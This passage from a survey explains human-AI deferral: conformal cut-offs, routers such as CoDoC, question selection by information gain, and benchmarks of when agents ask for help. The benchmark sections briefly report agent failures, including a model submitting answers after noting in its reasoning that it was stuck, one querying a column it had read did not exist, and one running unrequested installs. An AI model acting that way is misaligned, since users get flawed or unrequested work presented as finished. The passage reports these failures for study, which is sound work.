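The argument about ranks fails if new cases differ from the past ones. Feliren and colleagues measured how often the cut-off kept the right action at every step of a route. When they drew the calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, the average was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in buildings the agent had trained in and tested in new ones, only one of six combinations of model and dataset met the target. The method can still work after a change. Wang and colleagues kept their old cut-off for 80 missions with new objects and a different grid, and got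 98.1% right against a target of 95%. But a builder can't know in advance whether an old cut-off will still meet its target without labelled cases from the new setting.

A robot that succeeds in 90% of cases overall may succeed much less often in some types of case. Suppose it acts alone in 40% of cases and asks for help in the rest. If all its failures happen when it acts alone, it fails in a quarter of those cases. The builder should therefore measure accuracy separately for the cases in which the robot does not ask.

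**The burden of questions.** The cut-off depends on the target and the past scores, so the robot asks equally often whether a question takes a second or an hour. It can therefore ask too readily or not readily enough. With the penalties from the earlier example of the failing robot, and assuming calibrated probabilities, a robot with a probability of 0.80 should ask if the penalty for a question is 1, and one with 0.55 should act if the penalty is 6. The cut-off of 0.25 in the worked example makes the first robot act and the second ask. A builder can try several targets on held-out cases and choose the one with the lowest total penalty for questions and mistakes.

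**Other sources of failure.** KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. If a robot asks for help in 60% of cases and the person answers wrongly in 5% of those, a 90% success rate can fall to 87%.

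### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

KnowNo's rule takes account of the model's uncertainty but not the person's. That is reasonable when the person gave the instruction and knows what it meant, but a moderator or a radiologist can be wrong too. These cases call for the ideal deferral rule described earlier, which Nalisnick and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag. In symbols, the system should defer when

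P(person is right | x) > the highest probability the model gives to any class,

where *x* is the input and the model's probabilities are accurate. If a mistake costs 1 and the person's time also has a price, the person's advantage must be larger than that price.

Low confidence alone is the wrong test because the cases that are hard for the model may be even harder for the person. Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred scans and 100 clear scans with a rare sign of disease:

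| Scans | Model is right | Doctor is right | Choice if the system defers below 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred | 55% | 50% | Doctor | Model |
| 100 with a rare sign | 90% | 97% | Model | Doctor |

The low-confidence rule gets 140 scans right, fewer than the 145 the model would get with no deferral or the 147 the doctor would get alone. Giving each group of scans to the model or the doctor, whichever is more accurate on that group, gets 152 right.

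### Training a router

The program that decides who gets each case is called a *router* or *rejector*. To learn when the person is likely to be right, it needs past cases with the input, the person's decision and the right answer. One approach marks each past decision as right or wrong and trains a classifier to predict the mark. Another common design gives the model itself an extra output for deferral, so a network that sorts inputs into ten classes has eleven outputs.

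The records should include cases that the model handles well. If a hospital has doctors' decisions only for scans that were difficult for an earlier system, the router has no data on how well doctors do on the others.

Training can also improve the model on the cases it will handle itself. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that uses estimates of human error on each training case to choose a limited number of cases for people, then fits the model only to the rest. No known method finds the best division quickly in general (the problem is NP-hard), so the algorithm picks cases one at a time. In tests on medical diagnosis and content moderation, it gave people the cases where the model's error would have been largest.

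A router can waste people's time if it doesn't account for how uncertain the diagnosis is. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds this uncertainty to an existing method. In detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the original method deferred 69% of patients, while the new one deferred 36%. Both reached 0.96 on the F1 score, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms.

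### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they can't retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) presents CoDoC, a router designed for this situation. CoDoC receives only the software's confidence score, not the image. It is trained on the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past patient.

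CoDoC uses these records to estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of true diagnosis and clinicians' decision. It then calculates whether the clinicians or the software would do better at each possible score, and defers to the clinicians where they would. The builder chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

A simpler method is to search past cases for the range of scores in which deferral works best. But disease is rare in screening, so many ranges can do equally well on the available data. The UK breast-screening data used to fit CoDoC included only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimated distributions so that a few unusual patients do not determine where it defers.

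Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 women. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion may settle disagreements. One version of CoDoC either used the software's answer or deferred to this full process. It detected 68.3% of cancers, against 67.6% for the readers, and correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, against 96.1%. It reduced the readers' work by 66%. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, although the rates in its results table imply about 20%.

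Another setting detected 71.0% of cancers but correctly cleared only 95.1% of the other women. This loss counts as "non-inferior" under the paper's margin of five percentage points. About 16 in every 1,000 women in the test had cancer, so for every 2,000 women screened, this setting finds roughly one more cancer than the standard process and raises about 20 more false alarms. A screening programme would have to decide whether the extra detection justifies the extra false alarms.

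For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

All these tests replay past decisions. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2023) called them "hypothetical medical settings". In live use, the readers would see a different mix of cases and might perform differently.

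Radiologists and the model also had complementary strengths in a later system for liver scans, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. The combined system reduced the number of assessments radiologists had to make by 73.7% to 92.0%.

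### How much the router has to distinguish

A router's estimates can be right on average and still lead to poor choices. Suppose half of all posts are written in a regional slang, and a moderator is right on 95% of those and 75% of the rest. A model is right on 88% of each kind. A router that treats all posts as one group estimates the moderator's accuracy at 85%, which is correct on average but below the model's 88%, so it never defers and the team gets 88% right. If the router could identify the slang, it would send only those posts to the moderator, and the team would get 91.5% right.

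Nalisnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. A router is calibrated, relative to a given way of grouping cases, if its estimate of the person's accuracy matches their average accuracy within each group. Their theorem is that such a router makes the best possible choices if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is better. A router with coarser groups may still help, as CoDoC did using only a score, but it will miss some of the possible gain.

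The requirement is harder to meet when the person's expertise is more specific. If a moderator is especially good at judging one kind of joke in one dialect, the router has to recognise that kind of joke. A router that could recognise everything the moderator is especially good at would contain much of the moderator's knowledge, and the moderator might no longer be necessary.

If the person uses information that the system does not receive, the requirement can become impossible to meet. In the earlier example of the doctor and her long-standing patients, a router could not pick out those patients from the scans alone, however much training data it had. The loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the doctor or the model does better. For example, if the doctor also did better than the model on her other patients, the router could send her every scan and lose nothing.

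A builder can reduce the problem by giving the router some of the missing information, such as how long the doctor has treated the patient, or by combining the two answers instead of choosing between them. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the router the model's probabilities, which most existing designs leave out. Without them, the router has to infer from *x* alone both where the person does well and how confident the model is.

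### Language models that hand over cases

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a deferral rule for small language models that run on a local device, for example because medical records must stay there. A simple classifier called a *probe* reads the model's *hidden state*, the internal numbers the model has computed by the end of its answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. If the probability is too low, the system withholds the answer and passes the question to a person.

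On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a model with 4 billion parameters would have been wrong on 14.3% of questions without deferring. It deferred 8.7% of questions, which removed 32% of its wrong answers, so about half of the answers it withheld were wrong. The probe worked much better after the model had answered than before. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the probe ranked them correctly 83% of the time after the answer and 63% of the time before it.

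The probe also beat more common signals in five of six comparisons. On a test of general reasoning, when the system deferred 10% of questions using the probe, it answered 4.9% of all questions wrongly. That compares with 7.6% when it used the probability of the answer's text and 7.9% when it used a model trained to express its confidence. However, no person answered the deferred questions. HARISSA defers questions when confidence is low, so a builder would still need to check that the person does better on them.

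A system can also ask a person to judge only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, used language models to score 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They then added human scores for some aspects and predicted the average rating that reviewers gave each paper. With human scores for three well-chosen aspects, the average error was within 0.013 of the error with human scores for all ten.

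Their rule favours aspects where human scores vary in ways the model's scores do not predict, and where this variation affects the rating. A large gap between the model's scores and people's is not enough. If a model always scores clarity two points too high, the system can subtract two points without asking anyone. Rules that chose aspects by the size of the gap did substantially worse.

Reviewers had not scored the ten aspects separately, so Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract those scores from the written reviews. The same reviewers had also given the overall ratings, so the errors are probably lower than they would be in real use. The main finding still held when the aspect scores and the rating came from different reviewers.

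## Choosing which question to ask

Once a system has decided to ask, it has to pick a question. In the earlier example of the shrike and the mockingbird, asking about the beak changed the model's top answer, but asking about wing colour would have been useless because both birds have black and white wings. The standard method scores each possible question by how much its answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty.

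### Entropy and information gain

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely species have an entropy of 2 bits, and a species known for certain has an entropy of 0. For probabilities *p*, the formula is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Suppose a bird app gives four species probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.85 bits.

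The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

Suppose species 1 and 4 have a crest, species 2 and 3 do not, and people answer the crest question wrongly 10% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are then equally likely. A "yes" changes the four probabilities to 0.72, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.18, with an entropy of 1.22 bits. A "no" changes them to 0.08, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.02, with an entropy of 1.42 bits. The average is 1.32 bits, so asking the question reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits on average.

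If only species 1 has a red throat and people make mistakes at the same rate, the throat question gains 0.51 bits. The crest question gains slightly more because it divides the probability evenly. Mistakes reduce the gain much more here than an uneven split does, since a crest question that people always answered correctly would gain a full bit.

### Why the gain can differ from accuracy

Information gain does not measure how often the app will be right. In this example, one answer to either question raises the chance that the top species is correct from 40% to 63%. The crest question is better only if the app can ask again. With perfect answers, the crest question leaves two species and a second question identifies the bird every time. The throat question can leave three species, and the app is then right 90% of the time after its second question.

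The two measures can also disagree about which question is better:

| Question | People's error rate | Information gain | Top species right after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest (1 and 4 against 2 and 3) | 10% | 0.53 bits | 63% |
| Red throat (1 against the rest) | 10% | 0.51 bits | 63% |
| Crest (1 and 4 against 2 and 3) | 25% | 0.19 bits | 52.5% |
| Forked tail (4 against the rest) | 0% | 0.47 bits | 50% |

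If people often misjudge crests, the crest question scores worse than the throat question on both measures, even though it divides the species more evenly. The forked-tail question gains more information than the crest question because it shows for certain whether the bird is species 4, but it scores worse on the other measure because the app usually would not have named that species anyway.

An app that can ask only one question should therefore choose the one with the highest expected accuracy, or the lowest expected loss if some mistakes are worse than others. Information gain is more useful when more questions can follow, because it also counts progress that does not yet change the top answer.

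### Twenty questions about birds

The 2010 study *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* chose its questions by information gain. According to Razeghi and Qiu (2019), in *Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks*, it used 6,033 photographs of 200 bird species, roughly cropped to the bird, and 25 questions about visible features that covered 288 yes-or-no attributes. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the questions and marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite.

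The system started with a vision program's probabilities, asked the remaining question with the highest expected gain, updated the probabilities using the answer, and repeated the process. Because it chose each question only when it was needed, it didn't have to store a decision tree for every possible photograph and series of answers.

*Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a set of lecture slides by Hays, reports that the vision program alone identified 19% of the birds, people's answers alone 66%, and the two together 69%. In a second test, where each session stopped as soon as the system named the right species, adding vision cut the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43.

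The photograph therefore reduced the number of questions needed but added little accuracy. Razeghi and Qiu later reached 68.89% on the same photographs using only the answers and a better model of how people answer. Adding vision did not change that figure. Modern vision programs are far more accurate than 19%, so vision would contribute more today.

The method depends on a realistic model of people's mistakes. In their 2014 version, Branson and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions without a vision program. If every answer matched the species' official description, eight questions were enough to reach 100% accuracy, close to the theoretical minimum for 200 species. With real workers' answers, a system that treated every answer as correct stopped improving at about 20% accuracy. People disagree about whether a feather is brown or buff, and a single answer that did not match the description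 reduced the correct species' probability to zero. When the system learned from earlier workers how often each answer occurred, its accuracy kept rising with more questions.

The learned model also led the system to favour questions that people answered reliably and that split the species roughly in half, such as whether the bird had yellow underparts. Using the photograph changed the choice of question again. For one bird, the system with vision asked whether the throat was white and then got the species right, while the system without vision was still wrong after 60 questions.

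According to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, the 2010 system assumed for simplicity that people's error rates do not depend on the photograph and that their answers are independent of each other. Both assumptions can be wrong. Someone who sees a buff bird as brown may give the same wrong colour for the wing, the back and the belly. The system will then count this as three pieces of evidence and overestimate the gain from the second and third questions.

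Some questions have no useful answer because the photograph does not show the relevant part. The bird identifier in *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019) lets people reply "not visible". If someone gives this reply when asked whether the tail is black, the system also skips the questions about yellow and red tails.

### Counting seconds instead of questions

Two questions with the same gain can take different amounts of a person's time. The system in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) asks users to click on a part of the bird as well as answer yes-or-no questions. In the paper's illustration, clicking on the body took 3.0 seconds and saying whether the bill was black took 4.3. The system therefore chooses questions partly by how long they are expected to take. The 2014 version divides the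 expected gain by the average time earlier workers took to answer.

When Branson and colleagues replayed stored answers, random questions took an average of 42.27 seconds of human time per bird. Choosing by information gain reduced this to 32.52 seconds, and choosing by gain per second reduced it to the 20.53 seconds reported earlier. The system asked for a click first in about half of cases, then almost never again until it had used up the best multiple-choice questions. One click usually corrected the most damaging mistake about where the bird's parts were.

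Live users were much slower. Twenty people with no experience of birdwatching or the tool averaged 73.7 seconds per bird and were right 54% of the time. The vision program was weaker in this study, with 30% accuracy instead of 55%, but the replay had also left out the work of checking the suggested species. Many novices accepted a similar but wrong bird, such as the wrong sparrow. Three expert birdwatchers using the same tool took 31.9 seconds per bird and were right 93% of the time. Comparisons of ways to choose questions for novices should therefore include the time and mistakes of the final check.

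Novices were also faster with more practice. Those who had tried three example birds took 52.7 seconds per bird, compared with 99.6 seconds for those who had tried one, and the two groups were similarly accurate. Average answering times measured on first-time users may therefore be wrong for regular users.

### Which concept to check first

A concept bottleneck model poses the same problem when a person has time to check only some of the properties it predicts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several policies for choosing the order of checks.

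The simplest policy after random choice is to check the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. On bird photographs, this policy needed 12 checks to halve the number of species errors, while random choice needed 43. The difference was smaller when people checked groups of related concepts together, such as all the possible colours of one part. This policy then needed 7 of the 28 groups, and random choice needed 11.

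Asking about the most uncertain concept can be useless, because the species may not depend on that concept. Other policies therefore estimate how an answer would affect the predicted label. One sets each concept to "present" and then "absent", measures how much the label probabilities change, and averages the two changes, weighting each by the current probability of that value. Another uses the expected drop in the label's entropy, which equals the information gain if the person never errs. The policy based on expected change did best on a set of skin images, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the lead on birds.

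These policies need more computation. With 100 concepts, the part of the network that predicts the label has to run 202 times before the first check, instead of once. That part is usually small, and Shin and colleagues expect an expert's time to cost far more than running the network. They also show that random choice can be cheaper when the expert's time does not cost far more.

A cost for each concept makes the choice more realistic. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores each unchecked concept by

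q × (1 − q) × (change in the label's probability) / (cost of checking),

where *q* is the concept's predicted probability, and the change is the difference between setting the concept to "present" and to "absent". Suppose a model gives wing bars a probability of 0.5, but they would change the species' probability by only 0.05 and take 2 seconds to check. Their score is 0.006. A hooked beak with a probability of 0.8 that would change the species' probability by 0.60 and takes 4 seconds scores 0.024. The person should check the beak first, although the model is less uncertain about it and the check takes longer. Checking stops when the label's probability is out of the range in which the system declines to answer, when no remaining concept would change it, or when the person has made the allowed number of checks.

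*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also gives each concept its own cost and learns the order of checks for a model that is already trained. It assumes that earlier checks do not affect the cost of later ones, which is doubtful for photographs because someone already looking at the wing can report its colour and pattern together. Grouping related concepts is a simple fix.

The best order can also depend on how often people misjudge each concept and how the model uses a correction. In Shin and colleagues' main comparison, every check supplied the true value, so a concept that people often misjudge counted as much as one they always get right. A builder should lower the scores of concepts with high human error rates, as information gain does for the bird questions. In Park's model, checking one concept also updates the others (a black crown makes a black throat more likely), so a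 check can be worth more than its direct effect on the label.

### Clarifying questions from language models

A bird app can choose from a fixed list of questions. A language model has to write its own, and the uncertainty is often about what the user wants. The usual method has four steps:

1. Generate several plausible readings of the request, or several answers to it.
2. Write a number of candidate questions.
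3. Simulate the user's answers to each question.
4. Ask the question whose answers best separate the readings.

Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue without saying which year or which part of the company. The model generates ten interpretations, five for 2019 and five for 2020. For each year, four are about the whole company and one is about a division. Asking "Which year?" splits the interpretations evenly and gains 1 bit of information. Asking "The whole company or the division?" splits them eight to two and gains 0.72 bits on average. The model should ask about the year first.

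*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) calculates the gain in this way, averaging over the possible answers. It assumes that each reading implies only one answer, so the best question is the one whose answers divide the readings most evenly. The same assumption, that users answer perfectly, failed in the bird experiments. It is safer when users state a year than when they judge a shade of brown, but they can still misread a question or not know the answer.

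*CLAIM* (2026) instead measures how each candidate question affects the final answers. Several language models answer the request, and the system groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. For each candidate question, it adds the question and a simulated reply, then has the models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. The selected questions become training data, so a model can learn to write good questions without repeating all this computation for every user. The entropy can fall because the models agree on a wrong answer, so a builder should check accuracy separately.

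More informative questions are associated with shorter exchanges, at least in games. *GuessingGame* (2025) had language models find a hidden answer by asking open-ended questions. The expected length of a game was 43% shorter when information gain was one standard deviation higher. With a second measure of information gain, based on a database of everyday concepts, it was 19% shorter. These are correlations, and a model that asks better questions may also be better at using the replies.

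*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) examined the candidate questions models considered in a yes-or-no guessing game about geography. Larger models proposed candidates with higher potential gain. Smaller models partly made up for this by considering more candidates per turn. This suggests that generating a longer list in the second step is worth trying with a small model.

The simulated user can strongly affect which questions look good. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to play a user with a financial question, with instructions to give only the one detail requested, use fewer than 20 words and push back on vague questions. If the assistant asks for more details, the simulated user asks which details the assistant needs. A real user might well answer "2019, the whole company" and settle the year and the scope at once. The rules stop an assistant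 from getting everything with one vague question, but they may also make open questions look worse than they are with real users.

A more basic limit is that the gain depends on the readings the model has generated. If the user is asking about profit but all ten readings concern revenue, no question in the example will identify the right reading. If all ten readings are the same, every question has a gain of zero, even if that reading is wrong.

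Even with the right readings, information gain treats all uncertainty as equally important. Suppose a user asks for a script that resizes photographs. The model is evenly split on whether the new file names should use dashes or underscores, and it assigns a 10% chance that the user wants to keep the originals, which the script would overwrite. Asking about names gains 1 bit of information, and asking about the originals gains 0.47. But if a wrong name does 1 unit of harm and losing the originals does 100, a correct answer about names prevents 0.5 units of harm on average, and a correct answer about the originals prevents 10.

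*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting, so it can account for costs. The paper shows that the difference between these values equals the expected information gain if costs are zero and acting reveals nothing. Its experiments use questions whose answers depend on an unstated condition, and GPT-4o-mini simulates a user who knows the condition. A baseline that answered without asking scored about 0.50 to 0.56, and the methods that could ask scored higher.

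## Checking whether language models and agents ask at the right time

Many products let the model decide whether to ask the user for help. A coding agent, for example, may have a tool for sending the user questions and choose when to use it. To choose well, it has to recognize when it lacks something only the user can supply and judge whether the answer is worth interrupting them. Recent tests measure both abilities.

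### Asking when it can only lose points

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave 2,291 four-choice questions to seven open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each question, a model could choose an answer or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting deducted a fixed amount from the score, plus an amount for waiting. The prompt stated both deductions and the expert's accuracy, and the researchers varied all three to make 54 combinations.

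To maximize its score, a model should consult the expert when

its own chance of being right < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge.

With an 80% accurate expert, no fee and a waiting charge of 0.1, the model should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 70%. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5, even a correct expert answer leaves the model with −0.5 points, while answering wrongly itself leaves it with 0. Asking therefore always scores lower than answering, however unsure the model or accurate the expert.

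With this penalty, all seven models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In four of them, raising the waiting penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased asking by 12 to 14 percentage points, although it should have made them ask less. The expert's accuracy had little effect. When consulting carried no penalty, raising the accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

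The models did ask more often when they were less confident, but the terms for asking had very little effect on when they asked. The robot models that ignored the penalty for asking behaved similarly.

Part of the problem seems to be arithmetic. In a separate test with no knowledge questions, the models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger. But when they had to work out from the accuracies and the cost whether to answer or ask, they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the first token of the reply, so the models could not write out the calculation before choosing. Models that reason first may do better.

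A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers, including closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest price, 28 of the models asked on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those asked on clearly more than half. A rate of 5% or less was still plausible for the other 18, so the mistake is common but some models may avoid it.

Fine-tuning reduced regret by 59% to 87% in the three small models that You and colleagues trained, when tested on new questions with costs in the range used for training. Regret fell from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. However, the models became less consistent. An expert who is right 90% of the time and costs 0.2 is worth the same as a free one who is right 70% of the time, so a model should make the same choice for both. The models' choices differed within 5% to 10% of such groups of equivalent offers before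 training, and within 11% to 31% after.

The low figure before training is little evidence that the models decided well, since a model that ignores the terms is perfectly consistent. But the rise means a trained model may still respond to how an offer is presented. One of the three models also did worse than it had before training when waiting charges exceeded the range used in training. A builder who trains a model this way should test it on prices and wordings not used in training.

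### Noticing what is missing

In that study, the prompt offered help with every question. An agent working on a real task first has to discover that it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators took tasks that leading models could usually solve and introduced three to five *blockers* into each, which are gaps that an agent cannot fill by searching or guessing:

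- *Missing information* (42% of blockers): a query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick.
- *Ambiguous requests* (36%): a query must select countries in the Middle East, and people draw that region differently.
- *Contradictory information* (22%): a request concerns schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

The agent can ask a simulated answerer questions. If a question targets a blocker, the answerer supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

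Most blockers appear only once work has begun. On the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A product that asks all its clarifying questions at the start would therefore miss most blockers.

The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

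recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks five questions, and three of them each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its Ask-F1 is 0.67. Another agent asks 40 questions, and four of them resolve all four blockers. Its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.10, so its Ask-F1 is 0.18.

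Still, only the second agent can complete the task, because every blocker must be resolved. Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much a user minds a question or a mistake, so it can't be used to determine which agent a particular user would prefer. A user who can answer each question in a second may prefer 40 questions to a wrong result.

Trinh and colleagues also measured how often an agent completed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing details supplied and then with the option to ask:

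| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
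| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drops are large partly because an agent fails if it misses even one blocker. An agent that finds each of four blockers independently with probability 0.61 finds all four in 14% of attempts. At a probability of 0.90, it finds all four in 66%.

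The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's two models asked only one to two questions per task on average and built their solutions on wrong assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 read that a database column did not exist but used it in a query anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. Trinh and colleagues report this for 45% of one category of its failures on database tasks where it could not ask, but that category contained only 20 cases. Another language model sorted the failures into categories, and people checked samples.

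All four models found less than 40% of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models' extensive knowledge of common engineering practice leads them to fill gaps with a standard solution, even when the task needs something else.

### Training agents to ask, and later scores

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Training on 120 tasks of one type improved precision, recall and the pass rate on 30 held-out tasks of the same type. Performance on the other type also improved, but by less, which suggests that the model learned something more general than which database terms tend to be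 vague.

With four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25, so under these rewards, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. This threshold suits users who don't mind questions. A builder whose users are busy should increase the penalty. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.55 would raise the threshold to 50%.

Newer models do much better. The ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed the following scores on 5 December 2026, which appear to be the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts:

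| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

Some older models score higher in this ranking than in the paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24% of all tasks, so comparing models within the ranking is safer. There, the best score has roughly doubled since Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the rise could come from training on the tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public.

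A score of 77% also overstates what a user would experience, because a user normally gets one attempt. If attempts are independent, a model with this score could be passing as few as 39% of single attempts. The ranking omits how many questions each model asked. Every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so these scores don't measure whether a model refrains from asking questions when the instructions are complete.

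### Judging an action and taking it

An agent may have all the facts and still need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) covers both missing permission and missing facts with 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The proposed action either moves an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

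Pochampally gave ten models 48 of these scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged the proposed action by choosing a response. In the other, it got the task and a set of simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

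The cause is unclear because the second form did not show the proposed action or mention permission, and the model also had to work out its own action. Whatever the cause, a builder who wants to know how often an agent will ask has to give it tools and a task, because its answers to hypothetical questions may make it look more cautious than it is.

The wording of hypothetical questions also affects how often models choose to act. Across five equivalent formats of the same decision, that rate varied by 4.2 percentage points for the least sensitive model (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 for the most sensitive (GPT-OSS-20B).

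Agreement with people's judgments can be misleading too, because a poor method can score highly. To show this, Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a simple rule that chose a response by looking for certain words, such as those that suggest risk. The rule matched the majority view of three computer science students in 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But 96 of the scenarios form 48 pairs. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one important feature, such as whether the user can undo the action, and the rule's choice changed in only 9 pairs. The models' choices changed in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of pairs.

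Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because some of the pairs also differed in other ways, such as whether the user would lose money.

### How often agents ask in everyday use

Usage data can show how often agents ask real users questions, but not whether they should have asked. Anthropic found that its coding agent Claude Code stops for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Builders would want an agent to ask more on harder tasks, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect the figures.

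Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Users also let the agent run without any approvals more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

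Interruptions give a rough idea of how often the agent fails to ask. About a third of them supply missing technical context or corrections. If that share is the same for all users, such interruptions occur in about 2% to 3% of turns. An earlier question from the agent might have prevented some of them. But users also miss mistakes or notice them only after the agent has finished, so the number of times the agent should have asked could be much higher.

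Logs of individual sessions can show what went wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions between coding agents and real users, and labels the points where users correct the agent, reject its work, report a failure or interrupt. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. A clarifying question would not have helped, because the request was already clear.

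*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from that collection with 14,789 others to study where agents depart from what developers want. Both sets come from developers whose session logs are public on GitHub, and these developers may not represent those who work on private company code.

### What scripted answerers leave out

Most of these tests use simulated answerers, which make them cheap and repeatable but are much simpler than people:

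| Test | Who answers | How |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | A language model with a list of blockers | Gives the stored detail or "irrelevant question" |
| DelegationBench | A fixed message | Always approves the action |
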